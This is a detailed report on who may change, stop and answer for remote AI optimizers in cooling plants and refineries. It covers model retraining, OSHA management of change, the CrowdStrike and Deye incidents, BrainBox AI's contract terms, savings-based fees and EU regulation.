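Disconnecting can itself cause harm if another system depends on the link and staff don't know it. CISA advises owners to decide in advance when and where to disconnect, and to name the people who may do it without further approval. It recommends reviewing these plans at least every three months and testing them at least once a year. If there is time, staff should disable the optimizer before disconnecting it, so that the BMS makes a planned transfer instead of waiting for a timeout.

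## Who may change the model, the limits and the software

The vendor can change how the plant runs by retraining the model, editing a limit or installing new code. The next setpoint will then come from software that the site has never seen running. The site and the equipment maker can surprise the vendor in the same way by changing the plant's own programs.

### Seven things that can change

The table's second column describes the Trane trials, as far as Luo and colleagues document them. The other columns are a suggested arrangement for a commercial service.

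| What changes | Who changed it in the Trane trials | Who needs to know | Who should approve | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a network learns) | The developers, every day | Operators, through a version number on the screen | Site engineers, at least for the retraining procedure | The vendor |
| Objective | Presumably the developers | Site management and engineers | Site management | The vendor |
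| Limits | The developers, together with Trane | Operators and engineers | Site engineers | The vendor; the site, for limits in its own gate |
| Exploration rate and uncertainty margin | Presumably the developers | Operators and engineers | Site engineers | The vendor |
| Optimizer code | The developers | Site engineers and the equipment maker | Site engineers, after a test | The vendor |
| Site program that carries out commands | Presumably Trane | The vendor and the operators | Site engineers | The equipment maker |
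| Hosting | Not public | Site engineers and security staff | Site management | The vendor, often slowly |

In most rows, only the vendor can undo the change. The site can always switch the optimizer off, but it then loses the savings, so operators may put up with a mildly bad change for weeks.

Small configuration edits can have large effects. In the Trane trials, a "facility configuration" listed the sensors, the settings the optimizer could choose, its objective and its limits. Luo and colleagues give the example of a limit that keeps a chiller's setpoint at or below 42°F. Someone with access to the configuration could raise that limit to 48°F without retraining the model or releasing any code. A site that asks for notice of "new software versions" might never be told of the change.

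The uncertainty margin of one standard deviation is even easier to overlook, because changing it leaves the list of limits the same. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the model predicts a peak of 44.8°F, with a standard deviation of 0.3°F. Adding the full margin gives 45.1°F, so the software discards the setting. If a developer halves the margin, the total is 44.95°F and the setting passes. If the errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, a setting that only just passes would now break its limit about 31% of the time instead of 16%.

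Changing the optimizer's objective can help one department at another's expense. If the vendor sets the optimizer to minimize the electricity bill instead of energy use, the site may use more energy at night, when power is cheap, and less in the afternoon. This may please the finance department but not the staff who report the building's energy use, so site management should decide whether to make the change.

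### A new model every day

Daily retraining in the Trane trials could produce about 90 versions of the model at each site over three months. Nobody could have tested each version on the plant for long, since even the comparison with Trane's fixed rules took three months.

The developers relied instead on their automatic tests of known relationships in the plant. One test starts from a moment when the chillers had a 42°F setpoint, moves the setpoint half a degree up or down, and asks the model how energy use would change. For each such question, the software calculates

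error = |predicted change − expected change| ÷ scale

where the scale makes errors in different quantities comparable. The software averages the errors for each relationship, then averages across the relationships. A lower score is better. Luo and colleagues introduced the single score because the individual tests had become too numerous to read one by one.

An average can hide a model that has become worse in one respect. This example uses invented scores for three relationships.

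| Relationship | Yesterday's model | Today's model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a warmer chilled-water setpoint | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Effect of a second chiller at low load | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Effect of an extra condenser water pump | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Today's model has the lower average error, but its predictions about pumps are four times as far off. If the vendor releases it, the plant may start running too many pumps or too few. A site should ask for a maximum error on each relationship that matters to its equipment, as well as the average.

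The score was only the main criterion for releases, so people apparently still had some say. Luo and colleagues do not say whether every daily version had to pass or only new designs. A commercial customer should find out which applies to its own system, because a vendor could test each new design thoroughly and then leave the daily retrained versions untested.

The expected answers, which the developers took from cooling experts and the plant's own history, also become outdated. If the site replaces its condenser pumps with more efficient ones, the old answers about pump power become wrong, and a model that has learned the new pumps correctly may fail the test. The tests therefore need a review after any major work on the plant.

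Some changes described as retraining are much bigger than a daily update. At one stage the model still had not learned how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps draw a lot of power. The developers discarded the records from when fixed rules ran the plant, which had taught the model little about the pumps but made up roughly ten times as much data as they kept. If only the fixed rules had run the plant through a hot summer, the new model would also have lost its only examples of hot weather. A site should hear about a change like that before it takes effect, even if the vendor's code stays the same.

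### When the site's own program changes

Trane's side of the system changed too. Luo and colleagues report that the program that carried out the optimizer's choices was revised several times during the trials. Such changes can make a model's predictions wrong, even when they are improvements.

Suppose the optimizer requests one more pump, which draws 40 kilowatts. The original program starts the pump at once, adding 40 kilowatts to the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, the period the model predicts. An improved program waits ten minutes in case the request is temporary, so the pump runs for only five of the 15 minutes and adds about 13 kilowatts. The improvement may reduce wear, but in the optimizer's new records, starting a pump appears to add only a third as much power as before.

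After the site program changes, a model trained on all the data so far would learn from a mixture of records from the old and new versions. The developers can separate the records if each one includes the program's version number. Without it, they have to guess the date of the change, much as they would after an unannounced sensor recalibration.

A new model can also cause the opposite problem. For example, the site's engineers may have set the gate to block any change in flow above 500 gallons a minute because the optimizer rarely commanded one above 300. If a new version tends to command larger changes, the gate will start blocking some of them and the savings will fall. An operator who doesn't know about the new version may well suspect the pumps.

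If the site and the vendor both make changes in the same week, neither can easily tell which change caused a problem, especially when the weather is changing too. A shared calendar would prevent most of these overlaps. The equipment maker needs access to it as well, because it can also change the site program.

### What US process safety law requires

The main US workplace rule for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. The government's online text (eCFR) was current to August 13, 2026.

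The rule covers processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas, or of liquid with a flash point below 100°F, with some exceptions for fuel and storage tanks. It also covers listed chemicals above set amounts. It normally applies to refineries. It does not apply to most cooling plants in offices and data centers, because the usual chiller refrigerants are not on the list. It does apply to a large cold store with 10,000 pounds of ammonia in its refrigeration system.

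A covered employer must have a written procedure for management of change. Before changing process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer has to address

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who must authorize it.

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up. If the change affects the plant's recorded safety information, such as its safe temperature limits, the employer must update the record. If a modification to the facility is significant enough to require such an update, the employer must also carry out a safety review before startup.

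The exception is "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Swapping a worn pump for another that meets the same specification needs no review under this procedure. Moving an unchanged optimizer to an identical new server would probably qualify too. It is harder to decide whether a retrained model qualifies, because few plants have a design specification for learned weights.

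OSHA's guidance appendix lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes and "experimentation" among the sources of changes in process technology. This guidance adds no requirements to the rule, but a refinery would have trouble arguing that new optimizer code is not a change. It would also have trouble defending random exploration on a live, covered process without at least one review.

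"Change management" can mean winning staff acceptance, which is useful but different from reviewing the hazards of a technical change. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025), for example, credits Big West Oil, the Utah refinery, with a "robust change-management framework" that helped operators and engineers trust and adopt its AI applications.

### Which changes trigger a review

In a covered plant, a new version with different code, inputs or network design should go through management of change. OSHA's guidance directly supports this, and such releases are rare enough for people to review properly.

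Whether a widened limit needs review depends on which boundary it crosses. Suppose a column's operating procedures allow a temperature of 240 to 255°F at the top of the column, the recorded safe upper limit is 270°F, and the optimizer's upper limit is 250°F.

| New optimizer limit | Where it lies | What the rule probably requires |
|---|---|---|
| 254°F | Inside the range in the operating procedures | Arguably nothing, since operators may already run there |
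| 260°F | Outside the procedures, below the safe limit | Management of change |
| 275°F | Above the recorded safe limit | Management of change, new safety information and a review before startup |

The first row relies on OSHA's guidance that operators need flexibility within the established limits and that operation outside them requires review. Within those limits, an operator might run at 254°F for an hour on a busy day, but an optimizer may stay there for months if higher temperatures are more profitable. The guidance allows a checklist, reviewed by an authorized person, for minor, well-understood changes, which seems a reasonable minimum here.

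Daily retraining is the difficult case, and the rule can be read in two ways. Under the strict reading, the employer must review every retrained version of the model. The rule covers changes to technology and equipment with one exception, and a retrained model may choose new and possibly dangerous combinations of settings even within the plant's operating limits.

The practical objection to reviewing every daily version is the workload. If three people each spent an hour on every version, the reviews would take 1,095 hours a year, more than half of one person's working time. Most versions would differ little from the previous day's, and the reviewers would soon sign the forms without reading them.

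On the other reading, the employer reviews the retraining procedure once, as a single change, and each new model that follows the procedure is part of normal operation. Similarly, a shift change alters who chooses the setpoints, but nobody treats it as a process change if the incoming operator is properly trained and follows the procedures. In its guidance, OSHA also asks for operating instructions that explain the logic of control software. A description of a fixed retraining procedure would be easier to keep accurate than a description of the model, which a plant would have to update every day.

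Approving the procedure is better for routine retraining, provided the procedure has firm bounds. It should fix the model's design and inputs, the source of its training data, the tests it must pass and how far its choices may differ from the previous version's. The site gate should enforce the operating limits separately. The approval should expire, perhaps after a year, because the plant and the tests will have changed by then. If a vendor cannot describe its retraining precisely enough to write such a procedure, the site has good reason to review every version or refuse daily retraining.

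This is an interpretation, because the rule dates from 1992 and does not address software that updates its model of a plant every day. A refinery should settle the question with its lawyers and safety engineers before signing up.

### Contractors, trade secrets and a new owner

The rule has separate duties covering contractors who do maintenance, major renovation or "specialty work on or adjacent to a covered process". A vendor's engineer who retunes a refinery controller from another state may or may not fit that description. Some duties are clearly written for contractors who are on site, such as controlling their entry to process areas and logging their injuries. Others suit a remote vendor well. The employer must evaluate a contractor's safety performance and explain the hazards of the process, and the contractor must tell the employer about any unique hazards its work creates. A refinery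 could voluntarily apply these duties to the vendor with little downside.

Management of change is the employer's duty. A refinery cannot review a change it does not know about, so it needs a contractual right to be notified.

It may also need technical details that the vendor considers secret. The employer must give the people who analyze hazards all the information they need, including trade secrets, but may ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. This duty covers only what the employer can obtain. If the vendor has not revealed which inputs the model uses, the hazard team will have to work without that information unless the contract requires the vendor to disclose it.

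Even a reorganization can call for a review. The law firm Fisher Phillips cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on organizational changes that can affect a covered process, such as mergers, staffing changes and budget revisions. The memorandum concerns the employer's organization, so it may not apply when another company buys the vendor or when the vendor moves to a new cloud provider. But the risk is similar, because a refinery may lose support for its unchanged software if the vendor's new owner dismisses the engineers who understand the refinery's model.

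In voluntary principles from 2025, CISA and its partner agencies address AI more directly. They advise owners to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the working plant. They also advise owners to set safe operating bounds so they can tell when a model has drifted or changed in a way that affects safety. The agencies want AI models to be updated and validated regularly, but they do not settle whether each retrained version needs its own review. They note that current international AI standards mostly concern ordinary IT systems, so a plant cannot simply adopt one.

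### Releasing a change in stages

Under version pinning, the site stays on a named version until it agrees to move. This gives the site time to prepare and makes the optimizer's behavior easier to study. But a pinned model gradually goes out of date. A site might pin the model during a heat wave or a major repair and accept weekly updates the rest of the year.

Before a new version takes control, it can run alongside the current one without sending anything to the plant. An optimizer that acts every five minutes would make 2,016 decisions in a week, which engineers could compare with the current version's decisions. They would need to review only the largest differences. This reveals odd choices at no risk, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to them.

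A live trial should start small. A refinery can try a new version on one column before using it on others. A chiller plant is harder to divide, because the optimizer chooses the settings for all the machines together, but the site can run the old and new versions on alternate days. A two-week trial would expose gross faults but would be far too short to prove a 1% improvement in energy use, given how long the Trane trials needed to measure much larger savings.

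Vendors with many customers can also stage a release across sites, starting with a few volunteers. This works well for code, which all the customers share, but less well for model weights, because each plant's model learns from that plant's data. If a new version runs smoothly at a hospital in Ohio, that is some evidence that the code will work at a data center in Texas, but almost no evidence that the data center's own model will.

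Rollback means returning to an earlier version. The vendor has to keep the old model together with the configuration and data format it needs, because a newer configuration or format may not work with it. The site should have the right to demand a rollback at any hour, and its local rules should be able to run the plant until the vendor finishes the rollback.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

An outage in July 2024 showed that a customer can pin the version of a vendor's software and still receive a damaging change. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, let customers choose the latest version of the main program or one that was one or two releases older. It also sent out frequent files of "Rapid Response Content", which defined the suspicious behavior the program looked for. Choosing an older version did not hold these files back.

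According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty content file at 04:09 UTC on July 19. Windows computers that received it crashed if they were running version 7.11 or later of the program, including older releases that customers had deliberately kept. The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of devices were affected.

The fault occurred because the new file required the program to check 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed the mismatch because earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program had never had to read it. The automatic checker was designed on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be supplied, so it passed the new file. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked, which made the company wrongly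 confident in the fifth.

A remote optimizer could fail in a similar way. The model in the Trane trials took 62 inputs. If a vendor's new model expected a 63rd that the plant did not send, the software might crash, or it might read the wrong number and keep running. A fault can also stay hidden until conditions change. For example, tests run in cool April weather would miss an error that matters only above 95°F.

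CrowdStrike stressed that the content files were configuration data, not code. That distinction mattered to its release process, but the computers still crashed. An optimizer's vendor could similarly classify retrained weights or edited limits as data and exclude them from the customer's right to delay new software. That right should cover anything that can alter a setpoint.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, on July 29, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Likewise, restoring an optimizer's previous model will not restart a tripped compressor or recover a spoiled batch.

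Afterwards, the company changed its process. Its root cause analysis describes a small initial test, then release to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step and a rollback if problems appear. Customers can now choose where and when the content files are installed. These measures are sensible for an optimizer too, but the waiting periods may have to be much longer, because a computer that is going to crash does so within minutes, while the faults in a poor cooling model may not appear until there is a hot week.

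### Deye's inverters

In November 2024, some solar inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed an error message. Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. The affected inverters came from the Chinese manufacturer Deye, which also makes hardware and software for the US brand Sol-Ark.

The cause is in dispute. Deye told the news site heise online that only a few units, all in the United States, had displayed a message, and that it had not controlled them remotely. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized and display the message automatically if the check fails. Its contracts barred distributors from selling these models in the US, where they lacked the necessary safety certification. Sol-Ark said the units were Deye-branded and sold without authorization,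 and that it had no control over Deye's actions.

The BornCity blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* gives a different account, in which Deye shut down inverters in all three countries and only those without an internet connection kept working. EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), which jointly develop competing inverters, added that the messages on the screens referred to exclusivity agreements. That would suggest a commercial motive as well as a safety one, but both companies had an interest in pointing it out.

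Some of these claims are compatible. If the authorization check had to contact a server, it could have disabled connected units without anyone at Deye sending a command to a particular house. The countries involved and the number of units remain unresolved. On either account, the manufacturer's software could stop the equipment under a condition that some owners did not know about and could not override.

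A similar check could disable a plant's optimizer, for instance after a billing dispute or when a license expires. That would be tolerable if the local control system took over. It would be much worse if the check were in the local control system, which is possible when the same company supplies both. A buyer should ask for a list of every condition under which the vendor's software stops or limits its functions. The site's engineers can then test part of that list on a spare controller by disconnecting it from the internet and setting its clock to the day after the license expires.

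## What contracts and laws say about responsibility

When a remote optimizer damages a plant, the contract largely determines who pays. Refineries and their optimizer vendors rarely publish their contracts, so the best evidence again comes from buildings.

### One vendor's published terms

BrainBox AI, part of the Trane group, sells a cloud service called AI Control that sends commands to heating and cooling systems. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) covers liability, data and updates. These are standard terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones.

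The vendor's total liability, even for negligence, cannot exceed the fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. The vendor also excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, except where the law forbids this. Suppose a building owner pays $30,000 a year and bad setpoints wreck a $150,000 compressor. Even if the owner proves the optimizer caused the damage, it can recover at most $30,000, with nothing for lost rent. An owner with 20 such buildings under one agreement would have a cap of $600,000 and could recover the full cost of the compressor.

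A vendor that charges $30,000 a year has good reason to refuse unlimited liability for a customer's plant. But the vendor then pays for little of the damage that its choice of setpoints can cause, so the site should check whether its own insurance covers the rest.

The vendor promises that the service will substantially match its documentation. If it does not, the vendor must perform the service again. If the vendor cannot fix the problem within 30 days, the customer may cancel and get a refund of unused fees. Because the vendor can revise the documentation, a site should attach a dated copy, including the optimizer's limits and fallback behavior, to the contract.

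The customer keeps its plant data and licenses the vendor to use it for running the service. The vendor may also keep anonymized, aggregated data permanently and use it to improve its products. A customer that leaves has 30 days to ask for its data. The vendor owns the service's models, so the customer presumably cannot take the model trained on its plant data.

The vendor can make "non-material" updates at its sole discretion, though it promises reasonable efforts to tell customers about them. The terms do not define "non-material", and a vendor might put a retrained model in that category even if it changes every setpoint. The vendor can also change the terms on 30 days' notice. A site that wants the right to approve or delay changes should have it written into the signed agreement, which takes precedence over the general terms.

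The vendor may suspend the service to protect itself from legal liability, or when an invoice is more than 45 days old. Its support staff work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, so a site that finds a fault on Friday evening could wait 62 hours for an answer.

### Stopping the optimizer under the contract

BrainBox AI's *Service Delivery and Operations Terms* (2026) contains unusually clear rules for stopping and restarting a commercial optimizer.

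| Who stops AI Control | How | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | It suspends its commands | Only the vendor |
| The customer | Through the ordinary building controls | The customer, or the vendor with the customer's permission |
| The customer | Through a "Customer Control Override", a physical or software block in the BMS | Only the customer |

The agreement permits the customer to install a Customer Control Override but does not require it. The vendor must have no technical means of bypassing the override, but a site that never installs one does not have this protection.

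Other clauses make the customer's position less certain. The customer agrees not to disable or restrict the optimizer's control pathways except as the section on suspension permits. That section concerns extreme weather, grid instability, emergencies and "similar external circumstances", and a fault in the optimizer itself may not count as an external circumstance. The override clause has no such condition, so a customer could argue that it applies at any time, but it would be safer for the contract to state this.

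An override can also cost the customer money. The agreement treats manual overrides that impede optimization as "Non-Routine Events", along with sensor faults, repairs and changed temperature setpoints. During such an event, the vendor may limit the service while the customer keeps paying the full subscription, and may charge for restoring normal operation. An event does not count if the vendor caused it, so a site that overrides a bad setpoint from the optimizer has a good argument against the charge if it has logs to prove the setpoint was bad.

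### The customer's duty to supervise

Under the same agreement, AI Control remains subject to the customer's oversight and does not replace safety systems. The vendor's terms for ARIA, an assistant that answers questions about a building in ordinary language, are much stricter. BrainBox AI's *AI Enabled Services Addendum* (2026) makes the customer solely responsible for reviewing every result before relying on it. It also bars using ARIA in critical infrastructure, or where an error could reasonably be expected to cause physical or financial harm.

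The April 2026 agreement applies this addendum to ARIA and not to AI Control. This matters because nobody could review every result of an optimizer that sends thousands of values a day, and the ban on critical infrastructure could exclude many data centers. But the October version of the addendum covers AI services for "guidance, recommendation, and/or action", which could also describe an optimizer. A buyer should ask the vendor to confirm in writing which services the addendum covers.

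Johnson Controls, another maker of building controls, forbids customers to use its AI products for anything the law defines as "high risk", and accepts no responsibility if they do. The customer therefore bears the risk of misjudging whether a use is high risk, which is a difficult legal question. Automated Logic's *WebCTRL Cloud Master Subscription Customer Agreement* states that its services may rely on networks and platforms outside the provider's direct control, so a site can depend on companies it has no contract with.

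### Fees tied to savings

BrainBox AI charges a fixed subscription that rises by 7% a year, so after five increases the customer pays about 40% more. Under another common arrangement, the vendor receives a share of the energy savings. No meter can measure a saving directly, because it is the difference between what the plant used and what it would have used without the optimizer. The second figure is called the baseline. The parties usually estimate it from past energy use, adjusted for weather and cooling load:

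saving = adjusted baseline − measured energy use

fee = vendor's share × saving × energy price

The 400-kilowatt plant from earlier sections uses 9,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Its baseline is about 10,550, so it saves about 950 kilowatt-hours, or 9%, worth $114. If the vendor's share of the saving is 40%, the vendor gets about $46 a day and the site keeps $68.

The fee depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a tenant moves out and the plant's energy use falls by 10%, to 8,640 kilowatt-hours. If nobody adjusts the baseline, the apparent saving rises to about 1,910 kilowatt-hours, more than twice the real one, and the site pays $92 a day instead of $41. If energy use rises by 10% instead, the calculated saving disappears and the vendor earns nothing, even though the optimizer works.

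The vendor's payment also depends on which meters the contract uses. If warmer chilled water makes the building's fans use an extra 300 kilowatt-hours a day, the real saving is 650 kilowatt-hours, worth $78. The vendor would still receive $46 under a contract that meters only the chiller plant, almost 60% of the real saving.

Suppose the load is normal, but operators switch the optimizer off for five days because they distrust its choices in a heat wave. The cost to the site depends on whether the contract lets the vendor bill only for measured savings or also for savings the optimizer would have made had it stayed on.

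| Arrangement over the five days | Energy saving | Fee | Left for the site | Cost of the override to the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer stays on | $570 | $228 | $342 | – |
| Override, with a fee on measured savings only | $0 | $0 | $0 | $342 |
| Override, with a fee on presumed savings | $0 | $228 | −$228 | $570 |

Either cost is small compared with that of a wrecked compressor, but a savings guarantee can raise it sharply. Suppose the vendor guarantees savings of $36,000 a year and pays any shortfall, but the guarantee lapses if overrides total more than 100 hours. The five-day override lasts 120 hours, so if the optimizer saves only $30,000 that year, the site loses a $6,000 payment because of the last 20 hours. As the total approaches 100 hours, a manager has a financial reason to turn the optimizer back on before anyone has found the fault.

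A vendor paid by results needs some protection from a customer that switches the optimizer off without good reason. A fair contract could exempt overrides for safety, maintenance, comfort or a suspected fault, and require operators to record the reason. Regular test days on the local rules would also help keep the baseline up to date.

A fixed fee avoids disputes over the baseline, and overriding the optimizer does not change the fee. But it gives the vendor less financial interest in whether the optimizer saves anything.

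### What nine agencies advise buyers to request

CISA and eight other agencies published joint principles on December 3, 2025, that include a short list of things to demand from vendors. BrainBox AI's published terms meet some of these demands.

| What the agencies advise | What BrainBox AI's terms provide |
|---|---|
| Explicit details of AI features, a list of software components, and where the vendor hosts its models | General documentation; no promise of a component list |
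| Notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI may advise or act wrongly | Notice of security breaches affecting customer data; no similar promise for faulty commands |
| Operation on the premises, or without constant access to the vendor's cloud | AI Control runs from the cloud; the BMS can run the building without it |
| Agreed conditions for turning AI features on and off, with control given to the operator | The Customer Control Override, and suspension in extreme conditions |
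| A policy on data use and storage | A license to run the service, and permanent use of aggregated data |

The missing notice is a serious gap because a site cannot know on its own that the same software has gone wrong at another customer's plant. The agencies set no deadline for notice. A contract should set one in hours, since an optimizer can send hundreds of commands before the next working day.

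The agencies also advise owners to define AI security responsibilities, incident response and audit rights in cloud contracts. They want clear roles for everyone involved, to avoid confusion about liability after an incident. On physical safety, they say that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

The guidance is voluntary, so a vendor can refuse every item without breaking a rule. It is mainly useful in negotiation, where a small site can present these demands as the advice of seven governments and not just its own preference. The document lists the oil company BP and several security firms as contributors, but no optimizer vendor.

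### The standard for service providers

IEC 62443 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's series of security standards for industrial control systems. Part 2-4 covers companies that integrate or maintain these systems for an owner. It specifies security processes that mainly concern policy, procedure, practice and personnel (IEC, 2023). Because industries can select subsets of the requirements, called profiles, a vendor's claim to "meet 62443-2-4" means little until the buyer knows which requirements it covers.

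HMS Networks' *NIS2 requirements* (2025) matches controls in the series to NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors. These controls include giving users only the access they need, logging their activity, and getting the owner's approval before every remote connection. Approving each connection works for a support engineer who logs in twice a month. If an optimizer connects 288 times a day, the owner would instead have to approve the connection as a whole and set limits on its use.

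NIS2 covers larger refineries and data center providers, and it makes them responsible for managing security risks from their suppliers. Such a refinery or data center provider can use the IEC standard, which is not a law, to write security duties into a vendor's contract. These duties would not cover the quality of the setpoints, so a vendor could meet them and still run the chilled water too warm.

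IEC (2025) added guidance on connected devices and cloud functions in Part 1-6, published on December 19, 2025. Much of the series dates from before such devices were common. The preview lists a chapter on cloud-based functions, which covers how owners and cloud providers share responsibilities and why their contracts matter. Part 1-6 helps owners apply the existing standards while the committee revises them, and IEC will withdraw the part automatically after four years.

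### Whether EU law covers an optimizer

No EU law deals specifically with remote optimizers, but several cover parts of the arrangement. The table shows how these laws probably apply, though this can depend on how a vendor designs and sells its product.

| Law | Cooling optimizer | Refinery optimizer | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Probably not covered if it only saves energy; possibly covered if it protects a data center | Usually not covered; possibly covered as part of a regulated safety device | December 2, 2027, for listed uses; August 2, 2028, for regulated products |
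| Data Act, access to data | Covers data from connected equipment | Covers data from connected equipment | Since September 12, 2025 |
| Data Act, switching | Probably covers a standard cloud service | Probably does not cover a controller that runs on site | Since September 12, 2025; no switching charges from January 12, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Covers a vendor's gateway and probably the cloud functions it needs | Covers on-site software; cloud training is less clear | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |

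#### The AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The preamble gives the example of fire alarm controls in cloud computing centers.

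Data centers can count as critical digital infrastructure, so it matters what their optimizers do. An optimizer that only saves energy, and runs behind a site gate with working local rules and separate trips, is probably not a safety component. This argument is weaker if the optimizer's failure alone could overheat the servers. An ordinary office building is normally not critical digital infrastructure, whatever its optimizer does.

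Oil refining is not on the list of high-risk uses, even though a refinery accident can be much worse than an overheated data center. A refinery optimizer could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, such as those for pressure equipment, and that product needs an independent assessment. An optimizer that only chooses profitable targets would usually not qualify.

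If a system is high-risk, its provider, normally the vendor, must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and assess whether it complies before sale. The provider must also design it so that people can oversee and safely stop it. The deployer, normally the site, must follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider.

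A site can take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, as a data center might if it bought an optimizer to save energy and then made it the only protection against overheating. For systems that keep learning, the Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original one. This resembles approving a retraining procedure once under US process safety law instead of reviewing each day's model.

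None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to the dates in the table (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

#### The Data Act

Under the Data Act, the user of a connected product, such as a chiller that reports its readings, can obtain the data the product generates and have the data holder share it with another company. This helps a site whose equipment maker sells its own optimizer, because the maker cannot simply withhold the chiller's readings from a competing vendor.

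But the right covers only receiving data, so the equipment maker does not have to let a competitor's optimizer write setpoints. The right also excludes information that a company derives from the data with complex proprietary algorithms, so it probably does not cover an optimizer's predictions or its trained model.

The switching rules apply to cloud services and cap the notice a customer must give at two months. The move should then normally take at most another 30 days. Custom-built services get lighter rules. BrainBox AI's agreement requires 90 days' notice and does not allow termination for convenience in the first year. That notice period would be too long if the switching rules applied to a European customer. Even after a smooth switch, the site would have data but no trained model, and the new vendor would need time to learn the plant.

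#### The Cyber Resilience Act and product liability

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected hardware and software. It treats remote data processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A vendor's cloud service appears to meet this test if the vendor's gateway needs it to supply setpoints, but a pure cloud service that reaches the BMS through the customer's own equipment probably does not.

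Imubit's controller is software that runs at the refinery, so it is probably a product in its own right. The cloud that trains it is harder to classify, because the controller keeps running without the cloud.

Manufacturers must already report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. This would help a site after a break-in at the vendor, but the duty does not cover a badly trained model with no security flaw.

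A new EU product liability directive applies to products that enter the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduces. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for harms such as injury or damage to private property. A contract cannot remove their rights. A technician hurt in an accident might therefore have a claim against the vendor. The plant's owner could not use the directive to recover the cost of a compressor, so its claim would depend mainly on the contract and its liability cap.

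### Lithuania's limits on remote access

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that bars suppliers from countries Lithuania considers a national security threat, including China, from remotely accessing the control systems of solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kilowatts. New plants had to comply from May 2025, and existing ones had another year.

The law does not cover chillers or refinery units, though it could apply to a data center's large solar array or battery. It addresses the kind of control at issue in the dispute over Deye's inverters, but it does not cover careless vendors from friendly countries. A site that cuts off a manufacturer's access may also lose updates and remote repairs.

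In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers across critical sectors, including energy.

### The cooling failure at Equinix in Singapore

On October 14, 2023, cooling failed at an Equinix data center in Singapore that hosted systems for two banks, DBS and Citibank. Although no optimizer was involved, the case is useful because another company's command affected Equinix's plant and, through it, Equinix's customers.

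Equinix blamed a contractor for wrongly sending a signal during a planned upgrade that closed the valves from the buffer tanks, which hold a reserve of chilled water, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix blames Singapore outage on third party contractor*. The halls warmed up and the banks' computers shut down. About 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions failed, and the banks did not fully recover until early the next morning, according to the official account reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023).

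The outage lasted so long because both banks had trouble switching to their backup data centers, not because of the contractor's command. DBS had misconfigured its network, and Citibank had connection problems. Both banks had tested their backups every year without finding these faults.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2023), or MAS, which regulates the banks, allows a critical system no more than four hours of unplanned downtime in any 12 months. It expects banks to write its availability requirements into their contracts with data center providers, which it does not oversee. MAS therefore held the banks responsible, even though the first failure happened in another company's cooling system.

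DBS had suffered five disruptions in eight months. From November 1, MAS barred it for six months from making non-essential IT changes or acquiring new businesses. The bank also could not reduce its branch and cash machine networks until MAS was satisfied with its progress. In May 2023, before the cooling failure, MAS had already required DBS to hold about S$1.6 billion in additional capital.

Singapore Law Watch's *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays* reports that MAS let the six-month pause end on April 30, 2024, but kept the capital requirement. DBS (2024) listed improvements to its change management, incident management and system resilience.

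A data center that hires a remote optimizer could owe a customer far more for downtime than it can recover from the vendor if the vendor's contract has a low liability cap. This may happen, for example, to a data center that promises a bank no more than four hours of downtime a year and pays the vendor $30,000. The data center should compare the two contracts before it lets the optimizer control the cooling.
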